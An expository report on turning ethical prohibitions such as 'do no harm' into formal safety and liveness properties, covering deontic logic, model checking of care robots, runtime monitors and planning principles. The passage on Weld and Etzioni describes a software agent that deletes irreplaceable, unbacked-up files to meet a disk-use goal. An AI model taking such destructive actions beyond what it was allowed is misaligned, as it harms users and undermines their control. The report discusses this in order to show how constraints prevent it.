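# Translating normative prohibitions into formal safety properties for verified systems

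## Prohibitions, safety properties and formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to flood barriers, telephone switches and space missions, and more recently to robots in people's homes. For a machine that works near people, part of the requirement comes from ethics or law, often as a prohibition such as "do not deceive", "do not discriminate" or "do no harm". Translating such a prohibition means replacing it with a condition precise enough to prove.

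The maker of a care robot for an older woman who lives alone might instruct it to do no harm. A proof that the robot obeys must cover every possible run, but the instruction doesn't always determine whether a run complies. Lowering a tray onto the woman's hand is clearly harm. But people who fully agree with "do no harm" could disagree about whether the robot violates it by waking her at night to announce that the fridge door is open, or by staying on its charger while she forgets her five o'clock medicine. In *The fridge door is open* (2014), Dixon, Webster and colleagues verified part of the control software of a real household robot, the Care-O-bot, and described safety as showing that the robot does nothing that "(unnecessarily) endangers the person". Most of the difficulty comes from the word "unnecessarily", because the robot cannot sense whether a danger is necessary.

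### Norms and traces

A norm is a statement that requires conduct (an obligation), forbids it (a prohibition) or allows it (a permission). Deontic logic studies what follows from such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists "forbidden" and "prohibited" as two words for one status, the impermissible. The three kinds of norm can be defined in terms of one another. Forbidding an act means requiring that one not do it, and permitting an act, in the weakest sense, means not forbidding it.

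Programs have behaviour but no norms, and computer scientists describe that behaviour with states and traces. A state is a snapshot of everything the description keeps track of, such as where the robot is, whether its tray is moving, and whether the woman is within reach. A trace is one complete run of the system, written as the sequence of states it passes through. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) sets out the standard treatment, in which every trace is infinite and a run that stops repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set.

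To formalize "do no harm", someone must sort all possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A norm stays in force after someone breaks it, but a trace is only a record of what happened, so the formal description needs a way to mark a breach. A common way to do this is to label certain states as violation states. On some readings, harm is also a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. This makes it a relational property, which no single trace can satisfy or violate.

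### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (1977) divided the properties that programmers want to prove into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His examples were that a program never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it stops at all (liveness). Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, which is close to the vocabulary of norms.

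Alpern and Schneider made the wording exact. Write S for the set of states, and call a finite opening stretch of a trace a prefix. Then:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, for every infinite trace σ not in P there is a number i such that, for every infinite sequence β of states from S, the first i states of σ followed by β also lie outside P.
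- P is a liveness property if every finite run can still go on to satisfy it. In symbols, for every finite sequence α of states from S there is an infinite sequence β such that α followed by β lies in P.

A property is a safety property if every violation is certain by some identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. Despite the name, the definition has nothing to do with injury, so "The robot never turns its light green" is a safety property. "The robot eventually mops up anything it spills" is a liveness property, because however long the puddle has been on the floor, the robot could still mop it up. This distinction matters for ethics because some principles allow later amends to cancel an earlier wrong, and those principles are not safety properties.

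The distinction between safety and liveness does not match the distinction between prohibition and obligation. "Never leave her on the floor for good" is worded as a prohibition, but it is a liveness property because no finite observation can show a breach. "Remind her by five past five" is an obligation, but if the state includes a clock, it is a safety property because any breach can be detected at 5:05. Engineers often add a deadline to turn an obligation into something they can monitor.

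Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The rule "stay beside a fallen person until you have called for help, and do call" forbids leaving before the call, which is a safety property, and requires that the call eventually happen, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove that any property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, let C be the smallest safety property that contains P. C consists of the traces whose every finite prefix can be continued into a trace in P. It may include traces that are not in P, such as a run in which the robot stays beside the fallen woman for ever, always able to call but never calling. Let L contain every trace except these leftovers. The traces in both C and L are then exactly those in P. L is also a liveness property.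 If it were not, some finite run would have only leftovers as continuations. Removing these continuations from C would give a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of C.

Distinguishing safety from liveness is useful in practice because they need different proofs. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of rooms left to cross. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant.

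An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. It is the simplest kind of safety property, since a single state is enough to reveal a violation. "Never move the tray without having asked first" is a safety property but not an invariant over the tray's position alone, because checking it requires knowing what happened earlier. Lamport illustrated how to prove an invariant with two processes that share a buffer holding up to b messages. One process adds messages and the other removes them, and the invariant is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. His proof attaches an assertion to each point in each process and shows that the assertions hold at the start and that every step preserves them. Because there are two processes, the proof must also show that a step by one cannot falsify an assertion on which the other relies. The same requirement applies to a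 robot in a house, where the other process is a person.

### Always and eventually

Engineers usually write properties as formulas in temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. Pnueli (1977) reduced the prevailing notions of program correctness to two ideas, invariance (something holds throughout the run) and eventuality. Two operators express them:

- G p means that p holds now and at every later moment. G ¬(moving ∧ near) means that it is never the case that the tray is moving while the woman is near it.
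- F p means that p holds now or at some later moment. F reminded means that at some point the robot reminds her.

The operators can be combined, as in G (asked → F in_kitchen), which means that whenever the robot is asked to go to the kitchen, it eventually gets there. F on its own sets no deadline, so a robot that arrives a week later still satisfies the formula.

### Model checking a four-state machine

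Model checking tests such formulas automatically. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and a program called a model checker examines every path. If some path violates the formula, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A robot's tray is either still or moving, and a woman is either near or away. The robot follows one rule: start moving the tray only when she is away.

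| State | Tray | Woman | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | still | away | s0, s1, s2 |
| s1 | moving | away | s0, s3 |
| s2 | still | near | s0, s2 |
| s3 | moving | near | s2 |

The specification, the formal statement that the system is verified against, is G ¬(moving ∧ near). The checker starts at s0, from which it can reach s1 and s2. In none of these states is the tray moving while the woman is near. From s1 it can reach s3, where the tray is moving and the woman is near, so the specification fails, and the counterexample is the trace that begins s0, s1, s3. The robot followed its rule throughout, but the rule covered only starting the tray, and the woman walked up when the tray was already moving.

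If the engineers add a sensor that halts the tray in the same step in which she arrives, a step from s1 to s2 replaces the step from s1 to s3. The checker then finds only s0, s1 and s2, no matter how long it searches, and the specification holds as an invariant. Checking Lamport's two conditions by hand confirms this, because the start is acceptable and every step from an acceptable reachable state leads to another one. The proof depends on an assumption built into the table, that the brakes and sensors can halt the tray in that same step.

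The repaired machine still fails F moving, the requirement that the tray eventually move. The counterexample is an infinite loop, s0, s0, s0 and so on, because no finite execution is enough to show that a liveness property has failed. A machine with s0 as its only state would satisfy the safety specification. If "do no harm" were translated only as a ban on certain movements, a robot that never left its charger would comply while delivering no medicine.

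Real models are larger, but the procedure is the same. Dixon and colleagues translated the Care-O-bot's behaviour rules by hand into a model with 130,593 reachable states and checked seven properties, each in under 13 seconds. Three held and four failed, as they had expected. One of the failed properties stated that if the fridge door was open and the robot had not yet alerted the user, it would eventually announce that the door was open. This failed because a behaviour with higher priority, such as answering the doorbell, could run instead. Once the robot had scheduled the announcement, the guarantee held, since nothing could interrupt that behaviour.

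### What a proof establishes

A successful check shows that this model satisfies this specification. The result can be misleading if the model differs from the house or the specification differs from what people wanted.

Two studies of the Care-O-bot robot reached opposite results on corresponding properties. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, proved that if the robot registers an instruction to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there. In their first model, the person had six options each hour and the doorbell never rang. The property still held when they replaced those options with 26 activities, most of them taken from sensor logs of someone who lived in the test house for about four and a half days. In the other study, Dixon and colleagues found the corresponding property false. Their model let the doorbell,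 the television and the other sensors change at any moment. It also included priorities and interruptions, so a more urgent behaviour could displace the trip to the kitchen. The robot's rules came from the same source in both studies, but the groups differed in how much they included in their models, particularly in the world model, the formal description of the robot's surroundings.

The second kind of gap concerns validation, which asks whether a specification captures what people meant. Verification only checks the system against that specification. Webster and colleagues began with the requirement that the robot remind the person to take medication at 5 p.m. They verified a formula stating that if the clock shows 5 p.m., the robot will eventually believe that medicine is due, where a belief is a stored variable. The formula does not cover whatever turns that variable into a spoken reminder.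 The robot may well have given the reminder every time, but proving the formula does not establish that, and a model checker cannot detect the mismatch between the formula and the original requirement.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, responded to the first gap by changing the specification. They argued that because nobody can have a precise model of the real world, one should verify the system's choices rather than their effects, by proving that the decision-making program never selects a goal that it believes will lead to something bad. This proof doesn't need a detailed model of the house, and it separates accident from deliberate danger. It also changes the norm from "do no harm" to "do not knowingly choose harm", which a robot with a faulty sensor can satisfy while its tray comes down on someone's hand. Whether that change is acceptable is a question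 for validation, and no theorem will settle it. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that even their own definitions were correct, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts". They were writing about computer programs, where the bad thing is usually a wrong answer or a deadlock, which is easier to define than harm to a person.

Translating the principle into a formula therefore takes several decisions. Someone has to choose the logical form of the prohibition, define harm, and identify the machine states that can lead to it. They then have to write rules with exceptions and rank the rules for cases where they conflict. Finally, they have to test the result for faithfulness, the degree to which the formal property classifies cases as the original principle would.

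## Writing "forbidden" as a state that must never be reached

The simplest logical form for a prohibition is older than model checking. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed that ordinary logic can express "forbidden" and "obligatory" without a special symbol for either, by adding one sentence, V, which is true when someone has broken a norm. Engineers use the same idea when they label some of a robot's states as violation states and then prove that the robot never enters them.

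### Anderson's constant

Anderson started from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In it, □p means that p holds in every situation that is possible from the present one, and ◇p means that p holds in at least one of them. With V added, the three kinds of norm become:

- p is forbidden if p necessarily brings V: □(p → V).
- p is obligatory if the absence of p necessarily brings V: □(¬p → V).
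- p is permitted if p can hold without V: ◇(p ∧ ¬V).

Anderson also needed an axiom, ¬□V, which means that a violation is never unavoidable. The axiom rules out conflicting duties. If a care robot were both required and forbidden to phone the woman's daughter, V would hold whether or not it phoned. The axiom also rules out impossible duties, because a duty to phone when the line is dead would make V unavoidable. Anderson's logic therefore assumes that every situation has a compliant option. In a real house, an engineer has to prove that one exists. What a robot should do when none does, or after a violation, is a separate problem.

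One odd consequence is that whatever is necessarily true is obligatory, so the robot has a duty to ensure that two and two make four. Anderson's later version, from 1967, uses a stricter "if ... then", called relevant implication, in which the first part must have some bearing on the second. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, reads the V in this version as "the violation" or "the bad thing". Computer scientists also came to use "bad thing" for the event that a safety property excludes.

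The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the deeper worry that defining obligation by V is circular if V means that someone has failed in an obligation, though it adds that the reduction is formally useful either way. The circularity matters in practice for verification because the logic doesn't determine which situations count as V. Someone has to decide that, and the decision involves nearly all the ethical judgment.

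### From propositions to actions

Anderson's p stands for a proposition, whereas people usually forbid actions. In *A different approach to deontic logic* (1988), the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer moved the reduction into dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. There, [α]φ means φ holds after every execution of the action α, and "α is forbidden" becomes [α]V. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, that is, if at least one way of performing it ends without V.

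An obligation to do α is then a prohibition on not doing α, and defining "not doing α" turned out to be the hard part. "Not calling for help" might mean standing still, or it might mean doing anything other than calling. In *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), a retrospective on the system, Meyer recalls choosing the broader reading and needing a good deal of extra machinery to make it work for sequences of actions.

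Meyer's definition forbids an action only if every execution of it leads to V. Suppose that lowering the tray traps a hand once in a hundred times. The definition permits lowering the tray, because the other executions don't lead to V. A stricter definition forbids an action if at least one execution leads to V, but this permits very little in a house with people in it. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* reports that both definitions lead to implausible theorems. Formal verification uses the stricter one, since a single run that reaches V is a counterexample.

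In 1996, Ron van der Meyden pointed out another flaw in Meyer's system. Whether a sequence of actions was permitted depended only on the state in which it ended. So if someone who has killed the president may then open a door, it followed that they may kill the president and then open the door.

### Red and green

Van der Meyden's remedy was to judge each step. His models mark some steps as green, meaning permitted, and a course of action is green only if all its steps are. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven later coloured both states and steps green or red, and required that a green step from a green state end in a green state. If the system starts in a green state and takes only green steps, it can never reach a red state, by the same argument that proves an invariant.

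Colouring doesn't settle who is responsible. In the four-state machine described earlier, the state in which the tray is moving and the woman is near would be red. The step into that state must then be red too, even though the robot did nothing new in that step and the woman was the one who walked up. If "do no harm" covers only the harm the robot causes, and not the harm it allows, the model has to record who caused each step.

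Once V is a label on states, the prohibition becomes G ¬V, which means V is never true during the run. This also handles the case of the president and the door, because G covers every state in the run, including the one in the middle where the killing occurs. G ¬V meets the formal definition of a safety property. If a trace violates it, V is true in some state, say the i-th, and every continuation of the first i states also violates it.

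Some prohibitions concern the order of events, so the state must record what has already happened. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, a proposal for building checkable ethical properties into the development of AI systems, give the example of a dangerous action that first needs a human's authorization. They avoid past-time operators by giving the model a variable that becomes true only after a valid authorization. The property is that this variable is true whenever the dangerous action occurs.

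### Why the wording does not settle the class

The safety property G ¬V formalizes a prohibition, but an obligation can also be a safety property, and a prohibition can be a liveness property. Two rules for a patient-care robot show how this follows from the formal definition.

"Call for help within four minutes of a fall" is an obligation. Let the state include a timer that starts when the patient falls and stops when the robot calls, and let V be true whenever the timer shows more than four minutes. If a trace breaks the rule, there is a first state, the i-th, in which the timer has passed four minutes. No sequence β that follows those i states can remove the violation, so the obligation is a safety property. Because the state includes the timer, it is also an invariant. The model must make the timer advance, because otherwise a run in which the timer sticks at three minutes would comply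 even though the robot never calls.

A trace violates the prohibition "never abandon the patient for good" if the robot is away in every state from some moment on. The traces that obey it are therefore those satisfying G F with_patient, which means that at every moment, the robot will be with the patient at some later time. If this were a safety property, every violating trace would have a finite prefix that already rules out compliance. A trace in which the robot leaves after ten states and never returns has no such prefix. For any i, its first i states can be followed by a continuation β in which the robot is with the patient in every state, and the combined trace obeys the rule. The prohibition is therefore not a safety property. It is a liveness property, because β can follow any finite run.

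The sequence β may contain any states in the model, including ones this robot could never reach. The rule is therefore still a liveness property even if the robot has broken its wheels and can't come back. The classification depends on the rule and the set of states, not on the robot's abilities.

The second rule also has no state that could be labeled V, because at every moment the robot could still return to the patient. G ¬V can therefore express only norms that are broken at a specific moment. The usual workaround is to add a time limit, such as "never stay away for more than ten minutes". That rule is a safety property, but it is stricter than the original, because a robot that returns after eleven minutes breaks it while keeping the original. Choosing the limit is a decision about care, and the logic does not help to make it.

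### What a monitor can enforce

A safety property can be useful even when nobody can prove in advance that the system satisfies it, because a second program, called a monitor, can enforce it while the system runs. The monitor sits between the program and the machine, examines each action before it takes effect, and halts the program if the action would break the policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized exactly which policies such monitors can enforce. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result, only safety properties qualify. If a breach shows only in an infinite run, the monitor has no moment at which to intervene. If later actions could make up for a bad beginning, halting the program would cut off runs that were going to comply.

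This is attractive for a robot with a complicated or learned controller because the monitor only has to detect when the next step would enter V. That is much easier than predicting what the controller will do, although it does depend on the sensors.

But a monitor that can detect a violation cannot always prevent it. It can detect when the four minutes are up, but halting the robot then is too late. Halting it earlier guarantees the violation, because the clock keeps running and a halted robot makes no calls. Basin and colleagues refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A stronger kind of monitor can also suppress single actions or insert its own, and it can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. It could place the call itself just before the deadline, though it would then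 be doing part of the robot's work and would need to be verified too.

Sometimes V should remain reachable. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*, van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) describe a language for writing legal norms that a computer can execute. They argue that, from a legal perspective, no system can prevent all violations by design, because people interpret the same norm differently, norms conflict, and some duties fall on users whose freedom of choice the designers want to preserve. Violations must therefore be possible and observable, so that a penalty or compensation can follow. The designers of such a model deliberately let G ¬V be false and verify instead that the system registers each violation. One care home can use both approaches, requiring G ¬V for the robot's tray and recording V when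 a nurse forgets to sign for the medicine.

### Satisfied by doing nothing

The main drawback of the safety form is that the robot that never leaves its charger satisfies G ¬V whenever V can become true only through the robot's actions. Adding more prohibitions of this kind doesn't help, because the idle robot satisfies those too. Schneider's monitors rely on the same fact when they halt a program, since a halted program breaks no further rules.

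Stopping is harmless in much of computing. If a monitor halts a program before it sends a confidential file, nothing leaks, and at worst the user is annoyed. A robot that freezes with its tray over the table is similarly harmless. But stopping could be dangerous if the robot were halfway through lifting the woman out of the bath, or in the only doorway during a fire, because the situation can get worse while the robot stands still.

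A model checker can look for such cases. For each state the robot can reach, an engineer replaces the robot's next steps with "stay halted", leaves the surroundings free to act, and checks whether V can still come true. If V cannot come true, halting is safe in that state. The result depends on what V covers. If V means only "the tray is moving near the woman", halting the tray is always safe as long as the brakes work. If V also covers "she has been on the floor for more than four minutes and nobody has called", halting leads to V in many states.

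The usual fix is to add a requirement that the idle robot violates. The liveness property G (fallen → F called) excludes a robot that never calls, and the four-minute rule also excludes one that calls too late. The four-minute rule is a safety property, so a safety property can require action if the state includes a clock. The proof becomes harder because it must account for every delay between the fall and the call and assume that the phone network works. The added requirement may also conflict with the existing prohibitions.

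Drechsler and Plump illustrate the point with two traces. In one, a system detects a threat to someone's life, keeps the person's information confidential and does not help. In the other, it discloses the minimum necessary and helps in time. The first trace is better under the privacy rule alone. It fails only because they add an emergency rule that requires the system to help within a fixed time after detecting a threat.

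Even a rule this short is easy to mistranslate. Drechsler and Plump write the formula in the style of the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industry standard for stating what a hardware design must do, using the operator next_a over a window of two steps. In PSL, next_a requires the condition to hold at every step of the window, while next_e requires it at one or more steps. As written, the formula rejects a system that helps at once and has finished by the second step. Drechsler and Plump note that the precise encoding depends on the variety of PSL.

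### Obligation and time in one logic

The formula G ¬V represents the norm only through the label V. Some researchers prefer to keep an operator O for "it is obligatory that" and combine it with temporal operators, so that they can reason about who has a duty and when. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) does this for several agents at once ("STIT" is short for "sees to it that"). Under one of its axioms, an agent who has an obligation that something be so also has an obligation to see to it. For example, if the robot ought to make sure that the woman gets her medicine, it does not fulfil that duty when a neighbour happens to bring the medicine.

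In the usual semantics, Op ("p is obligatory") is true if p holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation, whether or not p actually holds. Verification therefore requires a way to relate these ideal alternatives to what the system does. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which concerns the use of people's financial data in mental health research, compiles obligations and prohibitions into logical constraints. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify a system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and run temporal-logic queries on the resulting model. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, come closer to trained systems. They present one algorithm that checks whether a learning agent has the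 right obligations and another that changes its policy to meet them, and they test both on abstractions of neural policies and on toy grid worlds.

The most ambitious claims come from Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*. They test a loan-approval system and COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They state five ethical properties for each and check them with Z3, an automated solver. The loan system satisfies three of its five properties and COMPAS satisfies two, and Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical. They acknowledge that the check covers decisions recorded in public datasets and is neither full model checking nor an inspection of the models. The larger problem is what the formulas mean once each symbol is tied to a column of data.

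| Requirement in words | What the formula comes to on the data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: decide on every application | Each application is approved or not approved | Satisfied |
| Loans: let rejected applicants appeal | A rejected applicant may be rejected | Satisfied |
| Loans: treat similar applicants alike | Applicants with close incomes and credit scores get the same outcome | Not satisfied |
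| COMPAS: assess people without using race | Everyone who is not African-American reoffended | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS: label nobody a reoffender without prior offences | Everyone ought to have no prior offences and no label | Not satisfied |

The property in the first row is a tautology. A bank that never decided any application would satisfy it, because an undecided application is not approved. The second row's result arises because the algorithm equates "may appeal" with "was rejected". In the fourth row, the symbol for "the system performs an assessment" refers to a column recording whether the person reoffended, so one white defendant who did not reoffend is enough to make the property fail.

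The last row contains a logical slip that is easy to make when translating prohibitions. Priya and Rao write the rule as not permitting the conditional "if there are no prior offences, then the system applies the label". By their own definitions, forbidding something makes its negation obligatory, and the negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B". The formula therefore requires every person in the data to have no prior offences and no label. They meant to forbid the conjunction of no prior offences and a label. In Anderson's style, one would let V be true when both hold and check G ¬V by searching the records.

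The third row does show that two applicants in the data had similar finances but different outcomes. Priya and Rao describe this as a gender-based disparity, but gender doesn't appear in the formula, and both applicants could be men. Testing whether gender made the difference would require comparing the system's decisions for the same applicant under two genders. That is a relational property, and a list of past decisions contains no such pairs.

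*Formal Raising* claims to have verified less. Drechsler and Plump wrote a short C program that compares candidate actions. Each action has a record of yes-or-no entries, such as whether it involves a deliberate lie or endangers a life, and the program prefers the action whose violations are less serious according to a declared ranking. They filled in the entries in their examples by hand, outlined the temporal rules for a later version, and did not test a trained model. Their sample specification includes rules such as "never endanger_human_life", but the program treats most of its "never" rules as preferences. It will choose a lie if the truth would endanger someone, so it does not guarantee G ¬V for these rules.

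Idleness is again a problem here, because an action called "do nothing", with every entry set to "no", has no violations, and no other candidate can beat it. Drechsler and Plump avoid this in their emergency example by recording that keeping a confidence is predicted to cause serious harm. Whoever fills in the record, rather than the program, decides that silence can cause harm.

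## What "do no harm" forbids under different ethical and official frameworks

Before an engineer can label any state V for "do no harm", someone has to decide which outcomes the rule forbids. Suppose a care robot gives a woman a painkiller that stops her pain but makes her feel sick. Another robot finds a man asleep in a burning room and pinches him, and the pain wakes him so that he gets out. Each robot hurts someone but leaves that person better off. People who sincerely accept "do no harm" might approve of both robots, neither, or only the one with the painkiller, and each answer follows from a different formal property.

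### Four principles for judging a plan

In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, formalizes several ethical principles for such plans. The principles apply to the whole plan, since an action that looks bad alone may be a necessary step towards something much better.

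In their model, a state gives each variable a value, and they call each pairing, such as nausea = yes, a fact. The robot chooses some actions, while other events, such as the spread of a fire, happen by themselves at fixed times. A function u assigns a number to each of the robot's actions and to each fact, negative if it is morally bad and positive if it is good. The utility of a state is the sum over its facts. For a plan with final state s, the principles are:

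- Utilitarian principle: the plan is permissible if u(s) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the robot could have reached.
- Do no harm: the plan is permissible if every fact in s with negative utility would still hold at the end after skipping any subset of the plan's actions.
- Do no instrumental harm: the plan is permissible if no fact in s with negative utility is a means to a goal. A fact is a means if the plan achieves the goal, but would not achieve it after one deletes that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions.
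- Double effect: the plan is permissible if (1) none of its actions has negative utility, (2) at least one goal fact has positive utility, (3) no goal fact has negative utility, (4) the plan does no instrumental harm, and (5) u(s) > 0.

Because of the phrase "any subset", a plan can fail "do no harm" even if it leaves a person no worse off than before. Suppose a woman's room is cold, and the robot turns the heating on and later off again. She ends up as cold as she began, and skipping both actions would change nothing. But skipping only the second would leave her warm, so the plan fails.

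Whether something counts as a means also depends on what would have happened without it. Lindner and colleagues explain why in an earlier version of the paper, using the example of a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves them in turn. Under an older definition, which was based only on the order of the actions and what each one required, Bob's wish for tea was a means to Alice getting hers, even though she would still get her tea without his wish.

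### The painkiller and the pinch

In the painkiller case, let pain be worth −3, freedom from pain +3, nausea −1, and everything else 0, including the act of giving the drug. The goal is freedom from pain. Giving the drug leads to a state worth 3 − 1 = 2, and doing nothing leads to a state worth −3.

In the other case, pinching the man sets hurt = yes. One step later, a sleeper who is hurt leaves the room, and one step after that, the fire kills anyone still inside. The goal is that the man is alive. His being alive is worth +10, dead −10, hurt −1, and everything else, including the act of pinching, 0. Pinching him leads to a state worth 9, and doing nothing leads to one worth −10.

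| Principle | Painkiller | Pinch |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible: 2 is the best total within reach | Permissible: 9 is the best total within reach |
| Do no harm | Impermissible: without the drug there is no nausea | Impermissible: without the pinch, hurt = yes is false |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible: without the nausea, the pain still stops | Impermissible: if the pinch doesn't hurt, he sleeps on and dies |
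| Double effect | Permissible: all five conditions hold | Impermissible: condition 4 fails, the others hold |

The utilitarian verdicts are based only on states in which all the timed events have happened, as in Lindner and colleagues' own examples. If the starting state, in which the man is alive and unhurt, were also included, its total of 10 would exceed the pinch's total.

Their examples are two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the tram onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can push a large man off a bridge to stop it. Pulling the lever gets the same four verdicts as the painkiller, and pushing the man gets the same four as the pinch. Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a negative utility, so it also fails condition 1 of double effect. An engineer who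 thinks pinching is bad in itself could give it a negative utility too.

Small changes to the model can reverse these verdicts. If the robot also has a drug that stops the pain without causing nausea, the utilitarian principle forbids the original painkiller, because the robot can now reach a state worth 3. The other three verdicts stay the same. To apply the utilitarian principle, an engineer must therefore list everything else the robot could have done.

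How long a harm lasts matters even more, because only harm that remains in the final state counts. If the pain of the pinch fades before the run ends, all four principles permit the pinch. The same is true of nausea that wears off. To count temporary harm, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true, which is how hurt = yes works in the table.

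This choice also affects whether the requirement is a safety or a liveness property. If we set aside the comparison with skipped actions and treat a finished run as repeating its last state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do, "no harm in the final state" becomes F G ¬harm, meaning that from some moment on there is no harm. This is a liveness property because any finite run could continue in a way that heals all the injuries so far. With the permanent record, the requirement amounts to G ¬harm, which is a safety property.

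The result also depends on how finely the model divides harms. Suppose the fire burns the man before it kills him, and the engineer records burns and pinches under the same fact, hurt = yes. He now ends up hurt whether or not the robot pinches him, so "do no harm" permits the pinch. "Do no instrumental harm" still forbids it, because his escape depends on the pinch hurting him. Lindner and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that a plan can pass "do no harm" and still fail this seemingly milder rule.

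### How hard the principles are to check

A plan can be shown to fail "do no harm" by naming one harmful fact and one set of actions that, if skipped, would avoid it, which a quick simulation can confirm. Showing that a plan passes requires ruling out every such set. A plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 subsets, and each extra action doubles the number. Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. "Do no instrumental harm" is equally hard to check, and so is double effect, which adds only conditions that are easy to check.

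Checking whether a plan satisfies the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. It requires showing that no plan could bring the robot to a better state, and this is as hard as planning itself. The proof takes an arbitrary planning problem and adds a free switch and a locked switch, each worth 1 when on. The robot can always turn on the free switch, but it can turn on the locked one only after solving the original problem. The plan that turns on just the free switch is then permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution.

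By contrast, checking a ban on certain actions, which is condition 1 of double effect, takes only one pass through the plan. The difference hardly matters for a care robot whose plans have six actions, since six actions have only 64 subsets, but it matters for a program that has to find a permissible plan among thousands of candidates. Benninger (2018) built such a search for "do no harm" in *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg. An ordinary planner ranks unfinished plans by their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost to come. Benninger added a penalty for each harmful fact that the robot could have avoided by doing less. The program can't discard a plan when harm first appears, because a later action might undo the harm, so it has to test each plan again when the plan reaches the goal. With a safety property such as G ¬V, it could discard the plan at once.

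### Causing harm and allowing it

A robot that does nothing always satisfies "do no harm", because a plan without actions contains no harmful ones. The rule would therefore allow a robot to leave a man asleep in a burning room. The First Law of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for his stories, closes this gap by forbidding robots both to injure people and to let them be harmed "through inaction" (quoted in Weld and Etzioni, 1994, *The First Law of Robotics*).

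Lindner and colleagues formalized this too. Under their Asimovian principle, a plan is permissible if no other plan would have avoided any of the harmful facts in its final state. Every plan that passes this test also passes "do no harm", but there may be no plan that passes. The robot could avoid hurting the man by doing nothing and could avoid his death by pinching him, so neither plan is permissible. The painkiller case has no permissible plan either, since one option leaves nausea and the other leaves pain. These cases contradict Anderson's assumption that a violation can always be avoided. The principle considers each harm separately and ignores any harm that avoiding it would cause, so a usable version would also have to rank harms.

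Double effect is less clear about inaction. Read literally, condition 5 rejects standing by, because the state in which the man is dead has a total of −10. The pinch fails condition 4, so the robot would again have no permissible option. But Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a sequence that reaches its goal, and standing by doesn't reach the goal of saving the man. On that reading, the principle doesn't apply to leaving him there.

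Weld and Etzioni themselves gave their planner narrower duties, which limit only what the planner changes. In their opening example, a user asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it hasn't backed up. They defined two constraints to prevent this. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action, and let C be a condition such as "this file still exists or there is a copy on tape".

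- dont-disturb(C): whatever satisfies C in W₀ must satisfy it in every Wⱼ.
- restore(C): whatever satisfies C in W₀ must satisfy it again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

If the tape condition is a dont-disturb constraint, the planner either copies a file before deleting it or finds another way to free the space, and it refuses the order if it can do neither. A restore constraint suits less serious matters, such as compressing files again after searching them, and the user's goal takes priority over it. Neither constraint requires the agent to repair what was already wrong. If a private file is readable by everyone when the agent starts, the agent may leave it that way.

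In this report's terms, dont-disturb is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a breach. Enforcing it takes little computation, since the planner compares each new action's effects with the constraints without examining other plans. For the sleeper, dont-disturb(he is unhurt) forbids the pinch even if someone orders it, but the corresponding restore constraint allows it if the pain has stopped by the end of the plan.

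Both conditions rest on the assumption that only the agent changes the world. Under that assumption, "the agent never makes C false" and "C never becomes false" mean the same thing, but they differ when a fire can also change the world. If the man in the burning room is alive in W₀ and the fire kills him, a robot that never moved has violated dont-disturb(he is alive) as written. A condition meant to limit the robot's own actions now requires it to rescue people. To keep the original meaning, the model has to record who or what caused each change, as it did for the red and green steps.

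### Whose harm, which harm and how far

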